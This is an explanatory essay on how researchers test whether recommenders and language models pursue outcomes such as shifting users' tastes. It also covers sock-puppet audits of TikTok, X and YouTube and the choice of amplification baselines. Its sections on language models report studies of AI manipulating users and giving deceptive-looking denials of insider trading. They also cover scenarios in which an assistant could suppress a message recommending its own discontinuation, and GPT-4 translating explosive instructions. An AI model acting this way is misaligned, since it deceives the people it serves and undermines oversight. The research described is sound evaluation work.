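A recommender always earns 1 if it matches the user's taste or always shows addictive content. If it always shows comedy, it earns 0.5 on average. If the user were guaranteed to watch whatever came up, always showing comedy would also earn 1, so a recommender that shows addictive content intends the user to watch. If some users fall asleep with the app running and this counts as watching, the recommender doesn't intend that viewing, because it would have happened under any policy.

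The same calculation shows that the recommender that matches tastes also intends the user to watch, so finding this intent doesn't distinguish manipulation from good service. The paper mentions in passing a different change to the environment that does distinguish them, which is to substitute a hypothetical user whom addictive content doesn't tempt. Always showing addictive content to that user earns nothing, so a recommender that adapts has to stop doing it, while one that matches tastes can carry on as before.

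Nothing in this example changes the user's taste. Testing for that requires at least two posts, the first of which can affect the user's taste. In an invented case, the user watches plain content with probability 0.6 each time. They watch outrage with probability 0.5 at first and 0.9 once an outrage post has shifted their taste. Showing outrage twice gets 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 expected views, compared with 1.2 for plain content twice and 1.1 for one of each, so a long-horizon system picks outrage both times.

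To test whether the system shows outrage first in order to shift the user's taste, we can freeze that taste so that the first post has no effect on the second viewing. Showing outrage twice then scores only 1.0, and the system switches to plain content, so the shift was a means to a higher score. The definition guarantees the shift instead, which leads to the same verdict. If the user's taste will change before the second viewing whatever comes first, the best plan is to show plain content and then outrage, for a total of 1.5. Both interventions remove the first post's effect on taste, so the choice of first post depends only on its immediate score, which is 0.5 for outrage and 0.6 for plain content.

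The table adds two variants in which outrage is more popular from the start.

| Expected views | Outrage rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | Outrage rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | Outrage stays at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage twice | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Plain twice | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Outrage twice, taste frozen | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Plain, then outrage, shift guaranteed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

If outrage starts at 0.7, the system picks it with or without the shift, so the frozen-taste test classes the shift as a side effect. That is clearly right when the rate stays at 0.7, because the change in the user then brings no extra views. It is less clear when the rate rises to 0.9, because the shift then brings 0.2 extra views. The full definition treats the shift like one of Alice's benefits. Guaranteeing the shift alone gives the alternative 1.5 views, and guaranteeing only the first viewing's result gives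 it 1.4. Guaranteeing both gives it 1.6, the same as showing outrage twice, so the shift is one of two joint reasons for the choice. The frozen-taste test can therefore class a change in people as a side effect even when it was one of the system's reasons, though not the deciding one.

A small change in the starting rate can also reverse the verdict. The shift counts as a means at 0.59 and a side effect at 0.61, although the two systems show the same posts and change the user equally. Nobody measures watch rates on a real platform precisely enough to rely on that difference. It seems better to report how much reward the system would lose if the user's tastes were frozen, rather than only whether its choice changed.

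### Retraining the system

The system in the example recomputes its best plan after every change, but a deployed ranker with fixed weights doesn't. If someone froze its users' tastes, the ranker would keep ranking by the same learned rule, and anyone applying the behavioural test naively would conclude that it had never intended anything.

Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat to discuss the same problem. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. The thermostat and the process that created it are therefore an agent when taken together. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't. A change can affect the policy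 only if it is made before the system settles on one.

Like Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering, this test requires retraining the recommender in a simulator where the posts it shows don't affect users' tastes. The tester must also decide how strongly tastes respond to posts in the ordinary version used for comparison. If that response is too weak, the test won't detect a real incentive to shift tastes. Outsiders also rarely have access to the training pipeline.

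A fixed policy can sometimes be tested for intent without retraining, if its input shows that the outcome is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues reinterpret earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end when a coin appeared in front of it, and so met the behavioural test for intending to get it. Both agents could see the coin, but an ordinary ranker has no input showing that a user's taste can no longer change.

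*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method that computes an "intention quotient" and a measure of agency for a single recorded run. If these are inconclusive, the method generates and analyses similar scenarios until it has enough evidence or reaches a preset limit.

The result also depends on whose policy the observer checks for a change. Suppose staff have set a ranker to multiply the scores of one party's posts by 1.5 because they want to win that party votes. Guaranteeing the votes wouldn't change the ranker, even after retraining, because the multiplier is written into the code. It would change what the staff do, since they could drop the multiplier and get the votes anyway. A test of the software alone would therefore miss the staff's deliberate bias. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition of intent to the designer's choices, so an outcome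 is intended if the designer structured the algorithm to cause it. But an observer can't rerun a company's decisions, so the evidence of the designer's intent is still the company's own records.

### What the test takes for granted

*The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that the behavioural test agrees with the full definition if the system chooses the best policy in every version of the environment and departs from the alternative only for strictly higher reward. Real training satisfies neither condition exactly. The test misses an intention if a recommender fails to find the better policy after the change, and it detects one that isn't there if the policy differs only because of random variation in training. Retraining several copies without changing anything would show how much variation to expect.

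To support applying the test to approximately optimal systems, the paper cites *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that a system that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. When the system falls slightly short of optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. This makes it more reasonable to treat the observer's causal model and the system's as roughly the same. However, the theorems cover only tasks where the decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that in turn affects the reward, such as classifying images, so they don't apply to a feed that shapes users' tastes.

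Logs of what a system already does are easier to use than an experiment, but they often can't show what it would do if a user's taste were fixed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this kind of prediction can fail even for a system that correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions. In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, and two models of the world fit everything an observer has seen. If a second drug then holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed value, the first treatment is better under one model and the second treatment under the other, so the observer can't tell which the AI would choose. Fixing a user's taste is the same kind of change. The data can sometimes rule out some choices, more often when the fixed value was already common, but in general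 someone has to make the change and observe what the system does.

The test also depends on how the observer describes the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what it means for a mouse in a maze to want cheese. It might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and behaviour that fits one description usually fits the others. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. This seems to be less of a problem when testing a feed, since whoever suspects it can say in advance which change in users worries them, but they can still pick the wrong change. If a system benefits from making users hostile to one particular party, guaranteeing that users develop a general taste for angry posts may leave its behaviour unchanged.

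The definition captures only direct intent, so a side effect counts as unintended even if it was foreseen. If a company knew its feed was making people miserable and kept it for the clicks, then under this definition it didn't intend the misery, though it may still be to blame.

### Trials on GPT-4

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because an observer can state the guarantee in the prompt. Ward and colleagues (2024) tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave it a scenario, added a sentence that fixed the outcome, and counted a change in the reply's meaning as a change of policy.

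In one trial, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. It told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical attention.

In another test, the system prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed that this was a good choice, but if the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting. The apple is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to any mention of fruit. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, recommends this kind of check, in which an intervention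 should change the target behaviour more than it changes closely related behaviour. In another version, the prompt said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 worked towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it.

The naive test failed in the fourth trial. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so by that test GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

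The researchers offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone about explosives. They compare this to a man who plans to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the word "C-4" changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user about explosives.

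The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive, so either change could have caused the refusal. A control would be a user who names C-4 but says they don't know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, naming the explosive could explain the original refusal without the guarantee. Freezing users' tastes in a simulator carries a similar risk. Fixed tastes are easier for a recommender to learn, and having more accurate information about users may be enough to change which posts it chooses.

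The guarantee test can show that a system is pursuing an outcome, but not where the aim came from. In the banana trials, GPT-4 pursued an aim that came from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term "emergence misattribution" for treating a strategy supplied by the prompt or by training as one that the model developed independently. If a company instructed its chatbot to promote a product, the chatbot could pass every test for intending to promote it, and the explanation would still be an operator's tilt.

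### Later tests on language models

A few exchanges with one model are only demonstrations, and apparent deceit in them may be chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Shkolnikov gives the example of a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, but the profit has no influence on the denial. He suggests looking at the scores a model gives each possible answer before it picks one, and comparing two kinds of falsehood. Denying a trade that happened protects the gains, while confessing to one that didn't happen has no such advantage. A model that prefers only the profitable falsehood is probably responding to the profit. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, he found deceptive-looking behaviour without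 the corresponding mechanism. He also found direct evidence that what the other party knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving them.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, which relied too much on anecdotes and attributed too many human traits to the animals. Partly in response to such criticism, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They placed 23 language models in 11 scenarios that gave them a chance to do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the AI. The researchers varied 12 facts independently and collected over 600,000 samples.

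One of these facts was whether the misbehaviour would achieve its intended outcome. This is close to the guarantee test, since a model that misbehaves to bring something about should stop when misbehaving can't bring it about. Other facts had the largest effects: stated goals, conflicts between the AI's goals and people's, instructions not to misbehave, and instructions about acting independently. The six facts that should matter to a strategic agent explained about as much of the behaviour as six that shouldn't, such as the date or the amount of filler text. The researchers call their division into strategic and non-strategic facts a judgment call, so we shouldn't read too much into this similarity. Still, it suggests that many of these models' misdeeds were only partly aimed at achieving an outcome.

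Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a problem that applies to the guarantee test. The misbehaviour they wanted to study was rare, so they had to adjust the scenarios until it appeared. Suppose a researcher tries many versions of a scenario in which a chatbot could profit from manipulating the user, keeps the version with the most manipulation, and then removes the profit. The manipulation will probably become less frequent even if the profit never mattered, because the high rate in the chosen version was partly due to chance. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of facts and on randomly chosen models.

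A model may keep doing something after it stops being useful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small grids. When a locked door blocked the path, the model collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. The drop from 100% to 17% suggests that the model collected the key mostly as a means of getting through the door. The researchers conjecture that the remaining pickups come from an association between keys and progress in games, learned in training. Because the model picked up the useless key in only some runs, a yes-or-no test on a single run could have shown either result.

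The researchers also trained a separate classifier to read the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. So an agent may fail to adapt because it has misread the situation, and behaviour alone wouldn't reveal this. It is less certain that the decoded picture drives the moves, because the model's choices changed only when the researchers edited its internal activity in all layers at once.

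Lack of effort can look like lack of intent too. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could do parts of a task, such as estimating the height of a block from noisy measurements, and used the results to calculate how well each model should do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. Most of the models, tested in spring 2025, fell short, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Those models are now old, but it is still true that a system that doesn't change its behaviour once an outcome is guaranteed may just not have tried to find a better plan.

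*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. The method can also search over possible goals. One example in the paper is a content recommender suspected of influencing users' preferences in an unknown direction.

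The score falls when a goal is easy to reach, because success is then weaker evidence of trying. If almost any feed would make users angrier, we learn little about what one particular feed is optimizing from seeing that it does. But measuring how easy the goal is requires running other policies in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues stress that the score can't be calculated from observational data alone.

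## Sock-puppet audits: what automated accounts can show

A sock puppet is an automated account that imitates a user so that researchers can record what a platform shows it. Outside researchers can open such accounts even though they can't retrain the platform's recommender or hold its users' tastes fixed. Because they script everything the account does, they know its whole history, which they never do for a real person. They can change one thing in that history and see whether the recommendations change too.

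### From a clean account to a comparison

In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) studied whether a user's politics affect the comments TikTok shows under a video. They created 25 accounts with no history. They planned to make ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning, and left five untrained as a control group.

To train the accounts, Yan and Wu had each one search by name for channels such as MSNBC or Fox News, because in a pilot, passively watching a large number of partisan videos hadn't been enough to produce noticeably political recommendations. Every day for three days, each account watched ten videos from each of five channels. Yan and Wu matched each left-leaning channel with a right-leaning one of the same type, with follower counts as close as possible.

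The researchers then checked whether the training had worked. TikTok videos play as soon as they load, and watching them may change later recommendations, so a script requested each account's main feed from TikTok's servers, saved the IDs of the first ten videos and disconnected before anything played. The researchers watched those videos in a separate browser and labelled them by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of its videos were political and more of them matched its intended side than the opposite side. Seventeen of the 20 trained accounts passed, four of them after extra training. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% leaned left.

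These 17 accounts and the five controls then opened 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 US election, and a script recorded the comments in the order each account saw them.

Even two accounts with identical training can see different orders, so a difference between a left-leaning and a right-leaning account means little by itself. For each video, Yan and Wu measured how much the comments differed between every pair of accounts and ranked the pairs from most to least similar. They then calculated

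$$R=\frac{\bar r_B-\bar r_W}{N(N-1)/4}$$

where $\bar r_B$ is the average rank of pairs from different groups, $\bar r_W$ is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and $N$ is the number of accounts. Two left-leaning and two right-leaning accounts, for example, make six pairs. If the two same-side pairs are the most similar, the average ranks are 1.5 and 4.5, and $R$ is 3/3 = 1. If politics makes no difference, $R$ is close to 0.

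All the accounts saw nearly the same comments. The order was also much the same for a typical video, but $R$ was above 0.25 for more than a quarter of the videos. Yan and Wu looked more closely at five videos with strong reordering and comments from both sides, and did not find that TikTok consistently put agreeable comments first. On some of these videos, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top than left-leaning accounts did, but on one they also saw more left-leaning comments in fourth place.

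### Follows, browsing and location

In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) also used automated accounts, in their case to separate the effect of Twitter's recommender from the effect of whom a user follows. Each of their 20 accounts started by following one Democratic or Republican Senate candidate and then added a few more follows every day. Twitter restricted two accounts, leaving 18 for the analysis. From 2 to 25 November 2022, around the US midterm elections, each account logged in twice a day and saved the first 50 tweets from both its algorithmic and chronological feeds. Each account's follows were the same for both feeds, so the difference between them came from the recommender.

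On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the algorithmic feed moved the average author 0.12 to the right. Having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one moved it 1.54, more than ten times as far. The algorithmic feed had larger effects on some other measures. It showed right-leaning accounts at least one election rumour in 28% of sessions, compared with 14% for the chronological feed. The audit doesn't fully separate the two effects, because half of the accounts had picked their new follows from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. Part of the network's apparent influence may therefore come from another Twitter algorithm.

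*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) tests whether reading articles on news sites, a large share of which run Google's trackers, changes what YouTube recommends. A sock puppet with a fresh browser profile first watches one sports video, because YouTube's homepage otherwise stays empty, and records the homepage's recommendations. It then visits 20 news articles and checks the homepage again, repeating this daily for five days. Some sock puppets use Chrome, which allows tracking by default, and others use Brave, which blocks it.

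The first results come from 100 sock puppets. In Chrome, the recommended videos became slightly more similar in wording to claims that fact-checkers had rated false, by 0.0134 on a scale where identical texts score 1. There was no such increase in Brave. This is weak evidence that YouTube recommends more misinformation, because a video debunking a false claim would also resemble the claim. Chouaki and colleagues call the results preliminary and haven't yet measured political leaning.

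A fourth audit tested the effects of location and expressed interest. Parents in Kyrgyzstan told ethnographers that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) ran sock puppets on computers there and used each one only once so that nothing carried over between trials. To see what new users get, they ran 232 trials in the capital, Bishkek, and 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. Research assistants from a university in Bishkek labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos from all the experiments.

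The recommendations were similar in both places, and most of what YouTube recommended to simulated children was not in Kyrgyz. Sock puppets that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to see fewer Kyrgyz recommendations while browsing than new users did. A child's own preference for Russian therefore can't be the whole explanation. But YouTube may have far more videos in Russian, or the people who watch Kyrgyz cartoons may mostly watch Russian ones afterwards. Escher and colleagues call this amplification of Russian, which is reasonable if the baseline is the language spoken around the child. If the baseline is the mix of videos available on YouTube, the amplification could be much smaller or absent.

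### The 2024 election on X and TikTok

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million tweets. They studied the tweets each account was shown from users it did not follow, which make up about half of a typical feed. A chronological feed leaves these tweets out, so the researchers used 30 "balanced" accounts as their baseline. These followed both parties' candidates and news outlets on either side of the centre. Another 30 accounts followed left-leaning outlets and Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning outlets and Republicans, and 30 followed nobody.

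Both partisan groups saw more of the authors who shared their politics, and fewer of those who didn't, than the balanced accounts did. But the accounts that followed nobody saw more from right-leaning authors than from left-leaning ones. Ye and colleagues measured exposure by weighting each tweet by the estimated chance that a user would scroll far enough to see it. Among the 20 authors whom X recommended most to these accounts, right-leaning authors received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%.

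The largest TikTok audit of the same election, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), reports 323 usable runs over 27 weeks and more than 280,000 recommended videos. An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the schedule. Every week the team opened 21 new accounts. In each of New York, Texas and Georgia, three accounts spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic-aligned videos and three watched up to 400 Republican-aligned ones. Three more accounts in Georgia skipped this training day. All 21 then spent six days watching videos from TikTok's main feed, ten at a time with an hour's pause in between.

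Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side. Much of the difference came from attack videos. The researchers' blog post about the project, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, reports that anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts.

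*Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit around the election, used about 200 sock puppets to study how the feed responds to an interest in news and politics. The accounts viewed over 217,000 different videos.

### Mirror-image accounts

The TikTok audit by Ibrahim and colleagues used two sets of accounts that followed the same script and differed only in political side. If the recommender treats the parties alike, and the parties' videos are equally plentiful and popular, both sets should get the same share of videos from their own side.

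Both sets of accounts run the same script, so a gap between them can't come from one side's accounts watching for longer, searching more or skipping more of the opponent's videos. This explanation is harder to rule out with data from real users, because Republicans and Democrats may use TikTok differently, and the feed would respond to that.

However, at least three other causes could produce the gap. A hypothetical recommender picks political videos at random but gives those from the user's own side three times the weight. With 50 videos from each party, the user's own side has a total weight of 150 and the other side 50, so every account gets 75% from its own side. The table shows what happens if something favours Republican videos by a factor of 1.5.

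| What differs between the parties | Own-side share, Republican accounts | Own-side share, Democratic accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 75% |
| Operator's tilt: staff multiply the weight of Republican videos by 1.5 | 82% | 67% |
| Supply: there are 60 Republican videos and 40 Democratic ones | 82% | 67% |
| Engagement: other users react 1.5 times as much to Republican videos, and the weight rises with reactions | 82% | 67% |

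With the tilt, for instance, a Republican account's own side has a weight of 225 and the other side 50, while a Democratic account's own side has a weight of 150 and the other side 75. Running more accounts would measure these percentages more precisely but would not separate the three causes, because all three produce the same feed.

Learned influence could also explain this pattern. Like the agent in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender might have learned to polarize users by showing them opposing content. If this worked better on Democrats, Democratic accounts would see more from the other side. A sock puppet has no opinions, so its feed can't show whether the extra videos change real users' opinions.

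The two sets of accounts also differed in more than party. Ibrahim and colleagues matched the channels used for training by followers and total likes, but the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones more often to officeholders. If TikTok has many more videos by independent creators than by officeholders, it could find close matches for the Republican accounts more easily. The researchers list this as a limitation. The asymmetry remained after they adjusted for public engagement figures such as likes and comments, but in the blog post they write that they can't say whether it comes from deliberate design, from the system's response to the content around it, or from both.

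### Unrealistic users, noise, detection and labels

Few people watch hundreds of videos from one party in a day. Ye and colleagues' accounts followed only news outlets, politicians and party groups, whereas real users also follow friends, footballers and others. Their accounts also never clicked, replied or reposted. These choices were deliberate, because anything else would have added differences between the groups, but they make the feeds less like a real user's. Duskin and colleagues defend passive accounts by noting that the least active three-quarters of Twitter users post a median of zero times a month. But people who never post still click and linger, and a recommender can learn from that. The TikTok accounts existed for only a week, so they provide little evidence about what someone who has used the app for years would see.

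Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content from their own side. This fits the audit's results but doesn't confirm them, because the respondents had shaped their own feeds and were relying on memory. Researchers can also make audits more realistic by training bots on the viewing histories of real users.

Random differences between identical accounts are a particular problem for small audits. The TikTok study had at most three accounts per side in each state in any week, so a gap in a single week could easily be due to chance, and the case for a skew depends on pooling many weeks. Splitting the data finely also makes chance findings more likely. For each of five videos, Yan and Wu compared the two groups at ten positions, once for left-leaning comments and once for right-leaning ones. At the usual 5%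 threshold, about five of these 100 comparisons could look significant even if politics had no effect. Yan and Wu present this part of their study as exploratory.

Platforms also try to detect and remove bots. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 runs and lost 244 to TikTok's bot detection, internet failures and their own minimum standards for data. They had reset every phone after each run, faked its location and built their own relay servers, because TikTok might have recognized the addresses of commercial ones. TikTok strengthened its bot detection after 11 November 2024, which ended the study before the inauguration, although they had hoped to continue. To keep the comparison fair despite the lost runs, they paired accounts from opposite sides in the same state and week and cut the longer record to the length of the shorter. This works less well if the surviving accounts are unusual.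 A platform could also recognize a bot and show it a different feed without blocking it. If this happened equally on both sides, the accounts would still be comparable, but their feeds would no longer represent what people see.

Most teams can't label hundreds of thousands of videos by hand, so they often use language models. Yan and Wu used GPT-4o, whose labels matched human labels on 84% of 100 test comments. Ibrahim and colleagues took a majority vote among three models, which they checked against human annotators. These models read English transcripts, so they missed anything conveyed by images or tone of voice. Such transcripts were available for only 23% of the different videos recommended, though the researchers found that videos without transcripts had a similar partisan mix.

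Overall accuracy matters less here than whether the errors favour one side. Suppose both sets of accounts really get 75% of their political videos from their own side. The model labels one in ten Democratic-aligned videos as Republican, perhaps because it misses sarcasm about Trump, and never makes the opposite mistake. The Republican accounts will then appear to get 77.5% from their own side and the Democratic accounts 67.5%, a ten-point gap produced entirely by labelling errors. The mirror-image design does not remove this gap, and a vote among three models helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Researchers could check for this by reporting error rates for each party separately.

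### What a default feed can show

According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), critics of automated audits commonly argue that a recommender reflects preferences it has learned from its users, so researchers can't say that it amplifies anything unless they account for how users behave. Defenders reply that clean accounts reveal what the system does by default, before a user's own activity obscures it. Duskin and colleagues call these defaults "algorithmic priors". To observe them, Ye and colleagues created their 30 accounts that followed nobody.

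The reply seems right about newcomers. An account that follows nobody and clicks on nothing has expressed no political preference, so its own choices can't explain a right-leaning feed. But its default feed can still reflect the choices of other users and of the people who write the posts. If right-leaning posts were drawing the most reactions on X that autumn, a ranker that favours popular posts would show them to newcomers without anyone at the company wanting that.

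An operator's decision can also have a partisan effect without a partisan aim. Ye and colleagues suggest that X's reported preference for paying subscribers may have helped political influencers. If more subscribers were on the right than on the left, this preference would tilt the default feed to the right, even if the company had adopted it only to sell subscriptions.

Efstratiou and colleagues looked for such causes in the feeds of 806 real Twitter users, collected in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones when users switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. Paying for verification made no difference to visibility at that time. The right-leaning advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether an account was verified, whether Musk had replied to it or reposted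 it, and its posting style, including how agitating its posts were.

This suggests that the algorithm wasn't responding to political side as such. It is weaker evidence against deliberate tilting by the operator, because one of the controls was attention from Musk, the platform's owner. If engineers had deliberately boosted Musk and the accounts around him, controlling for his attention would have removed the effect of that boost from the comparison.

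## Counterfactual evaluation: what would have been shown or watched otherwise

Whether a platform amplifies angry posts depends on the baseline researchers compare its ranked feed with. On the hypothetical platform, 20 of every 100 posts in the ranked feed are angry. The table compares that same feed with different baselines.

| Baseline | Angry posts per 100 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | 10 | 2 |
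| Random draw from everything on the platform | 25 | 0.8 |
| A rival company's ranker | 40 | 0.5 |
| No platform: what the same people would have read elsewhere | 5 | 4 |

The platform amplifies angry posts relative to two of these baselines and suppresses them relative to the other two. All four figures can be right. For instance, if a few angry writers post all day but hardly anyone follows them, their posts will be common in a random sample but rare in a chronological feed.

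Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, find no obviously impartial baseline for measuring amplification. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item would be useless. Researchers can't always get the baseline they want, either. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok removed the bots without interests that were meant to supply a neutral comparison. In November 2025, EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping algorithmic amplification* still found no universal definition of "amplification".

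Using a chronological feed as the baseline can also hide favouritism, because past favouritism may have affected whom people follow. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich demonstrate this with a simulation in *The Myth of the Algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Each of 100 accounts posts a random number in every round, and the ranked feed shows each user the posts closest to their own number. A favoured group gets a bonus that makes its posts count as closer than they are. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compare how often the favoured accounts appear in the ranked feed and in a chronological one.

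If the bonus has been the same throughout, measured amplification is about 1 however large the bonus is, because the follow lists contain the same bias as the ranking. If the platform has just cut a large bonus to a small one, the result is below 1, so the platform appears to be holding back accounts that it is still boosting unfairly. If the follow lists formed without any bonus, the same calculation shows that a large bonus gives these accounts about four times the exposure.

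A user's own past choices are another possible baseline, and against that baseline even random recommendations can show amplification. In one test in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025), which covers works with content warnings such as blood and gore, the recommender that picked works at random had the highest amplification.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, propose a narrower term, "relative algorithmic amplification", for the change in what people see under one algorithm compared with a named alternative, with user behaviour held constant. They also want researchers to count how often people see the content, rather than how often they like it, and to state the period measured. The main difficulty is holding behaviour constant, because people react to the feed they get.

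For an online shop, the natural baseline may be no recommender at all. Someone who clicks on a recommended hat after looking at winter gloves might have searched for a hat anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) used the browsing records of 2.1 million people to estimate how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations led to products people would have visited anyway. It looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the product recommended next to them stayed flat. Flat direct visits suggest that the jump didn't bring extra demand for the recommended product.

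Suppose a book usually gets 100 visits a day, and 12 visitors click through to a recommended book. After its author appears on television, it gets 1,100 visits and 42 such clicks. The extra 1,000 visits produced 30 clicks, or 3 per 100, so the recommendation seems to cause about 3 of the usual 12 clicks. The other 9 would have happened without it. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 4,000 real jumps in traffic and estimated that at least 75% of the click-throughs would have happened anyway. The estimate assumes that people who arrive during a jump respond to recommendations like everyone else, which is doubtful if they came for one particular book.

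### A baseline for changes in preference

Tastes change without any recommender, so a claim that a system changed what people want needs a baseline too. One possible baseline is what the same people wanted before. Carroll and colleagues object in their paper on manipulation that this implicitly treats any significant change as harmful, although people change anyway, often for the better, for instance by following the news.

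In the simulation that compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore also used what they call "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these are the changes that would occur in a user who could see and process all the content there is and choose freely from it. No such user exists, so the researchers substituted a user with a random feed. They then measured how far a recommender had moved people by asking how much less they would have valued the same items with their natural preferences:

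$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rec}})-\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{nat}})\big]$$

Here $\hat r_t(u)$ is the value of the item chosen at step $t$ to someone with preferences $u$. The preferences $u^{\text{rec}}$ develop under the recommender and $u^{\text{nat}}$ under the random feed. $D$ is 5.71 − 2.01 = 3.70 for the myopic recommender and 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58 for the long-horizon one. Another long-horizon recommender had a training objective that gave credit for items users would have valued with their starting and natural preferences. This reduced $D$ to 0.71 but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28.

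Nobody can observe preferences directly on a real platform, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model correctly rated the recommender with the modified objective above the ordinary recommender, but it estimated the latter's $D$ at 3.53 instead of 8.58. A platform that relied on such a model might therefore notice a problem but greatly underestimate its size.

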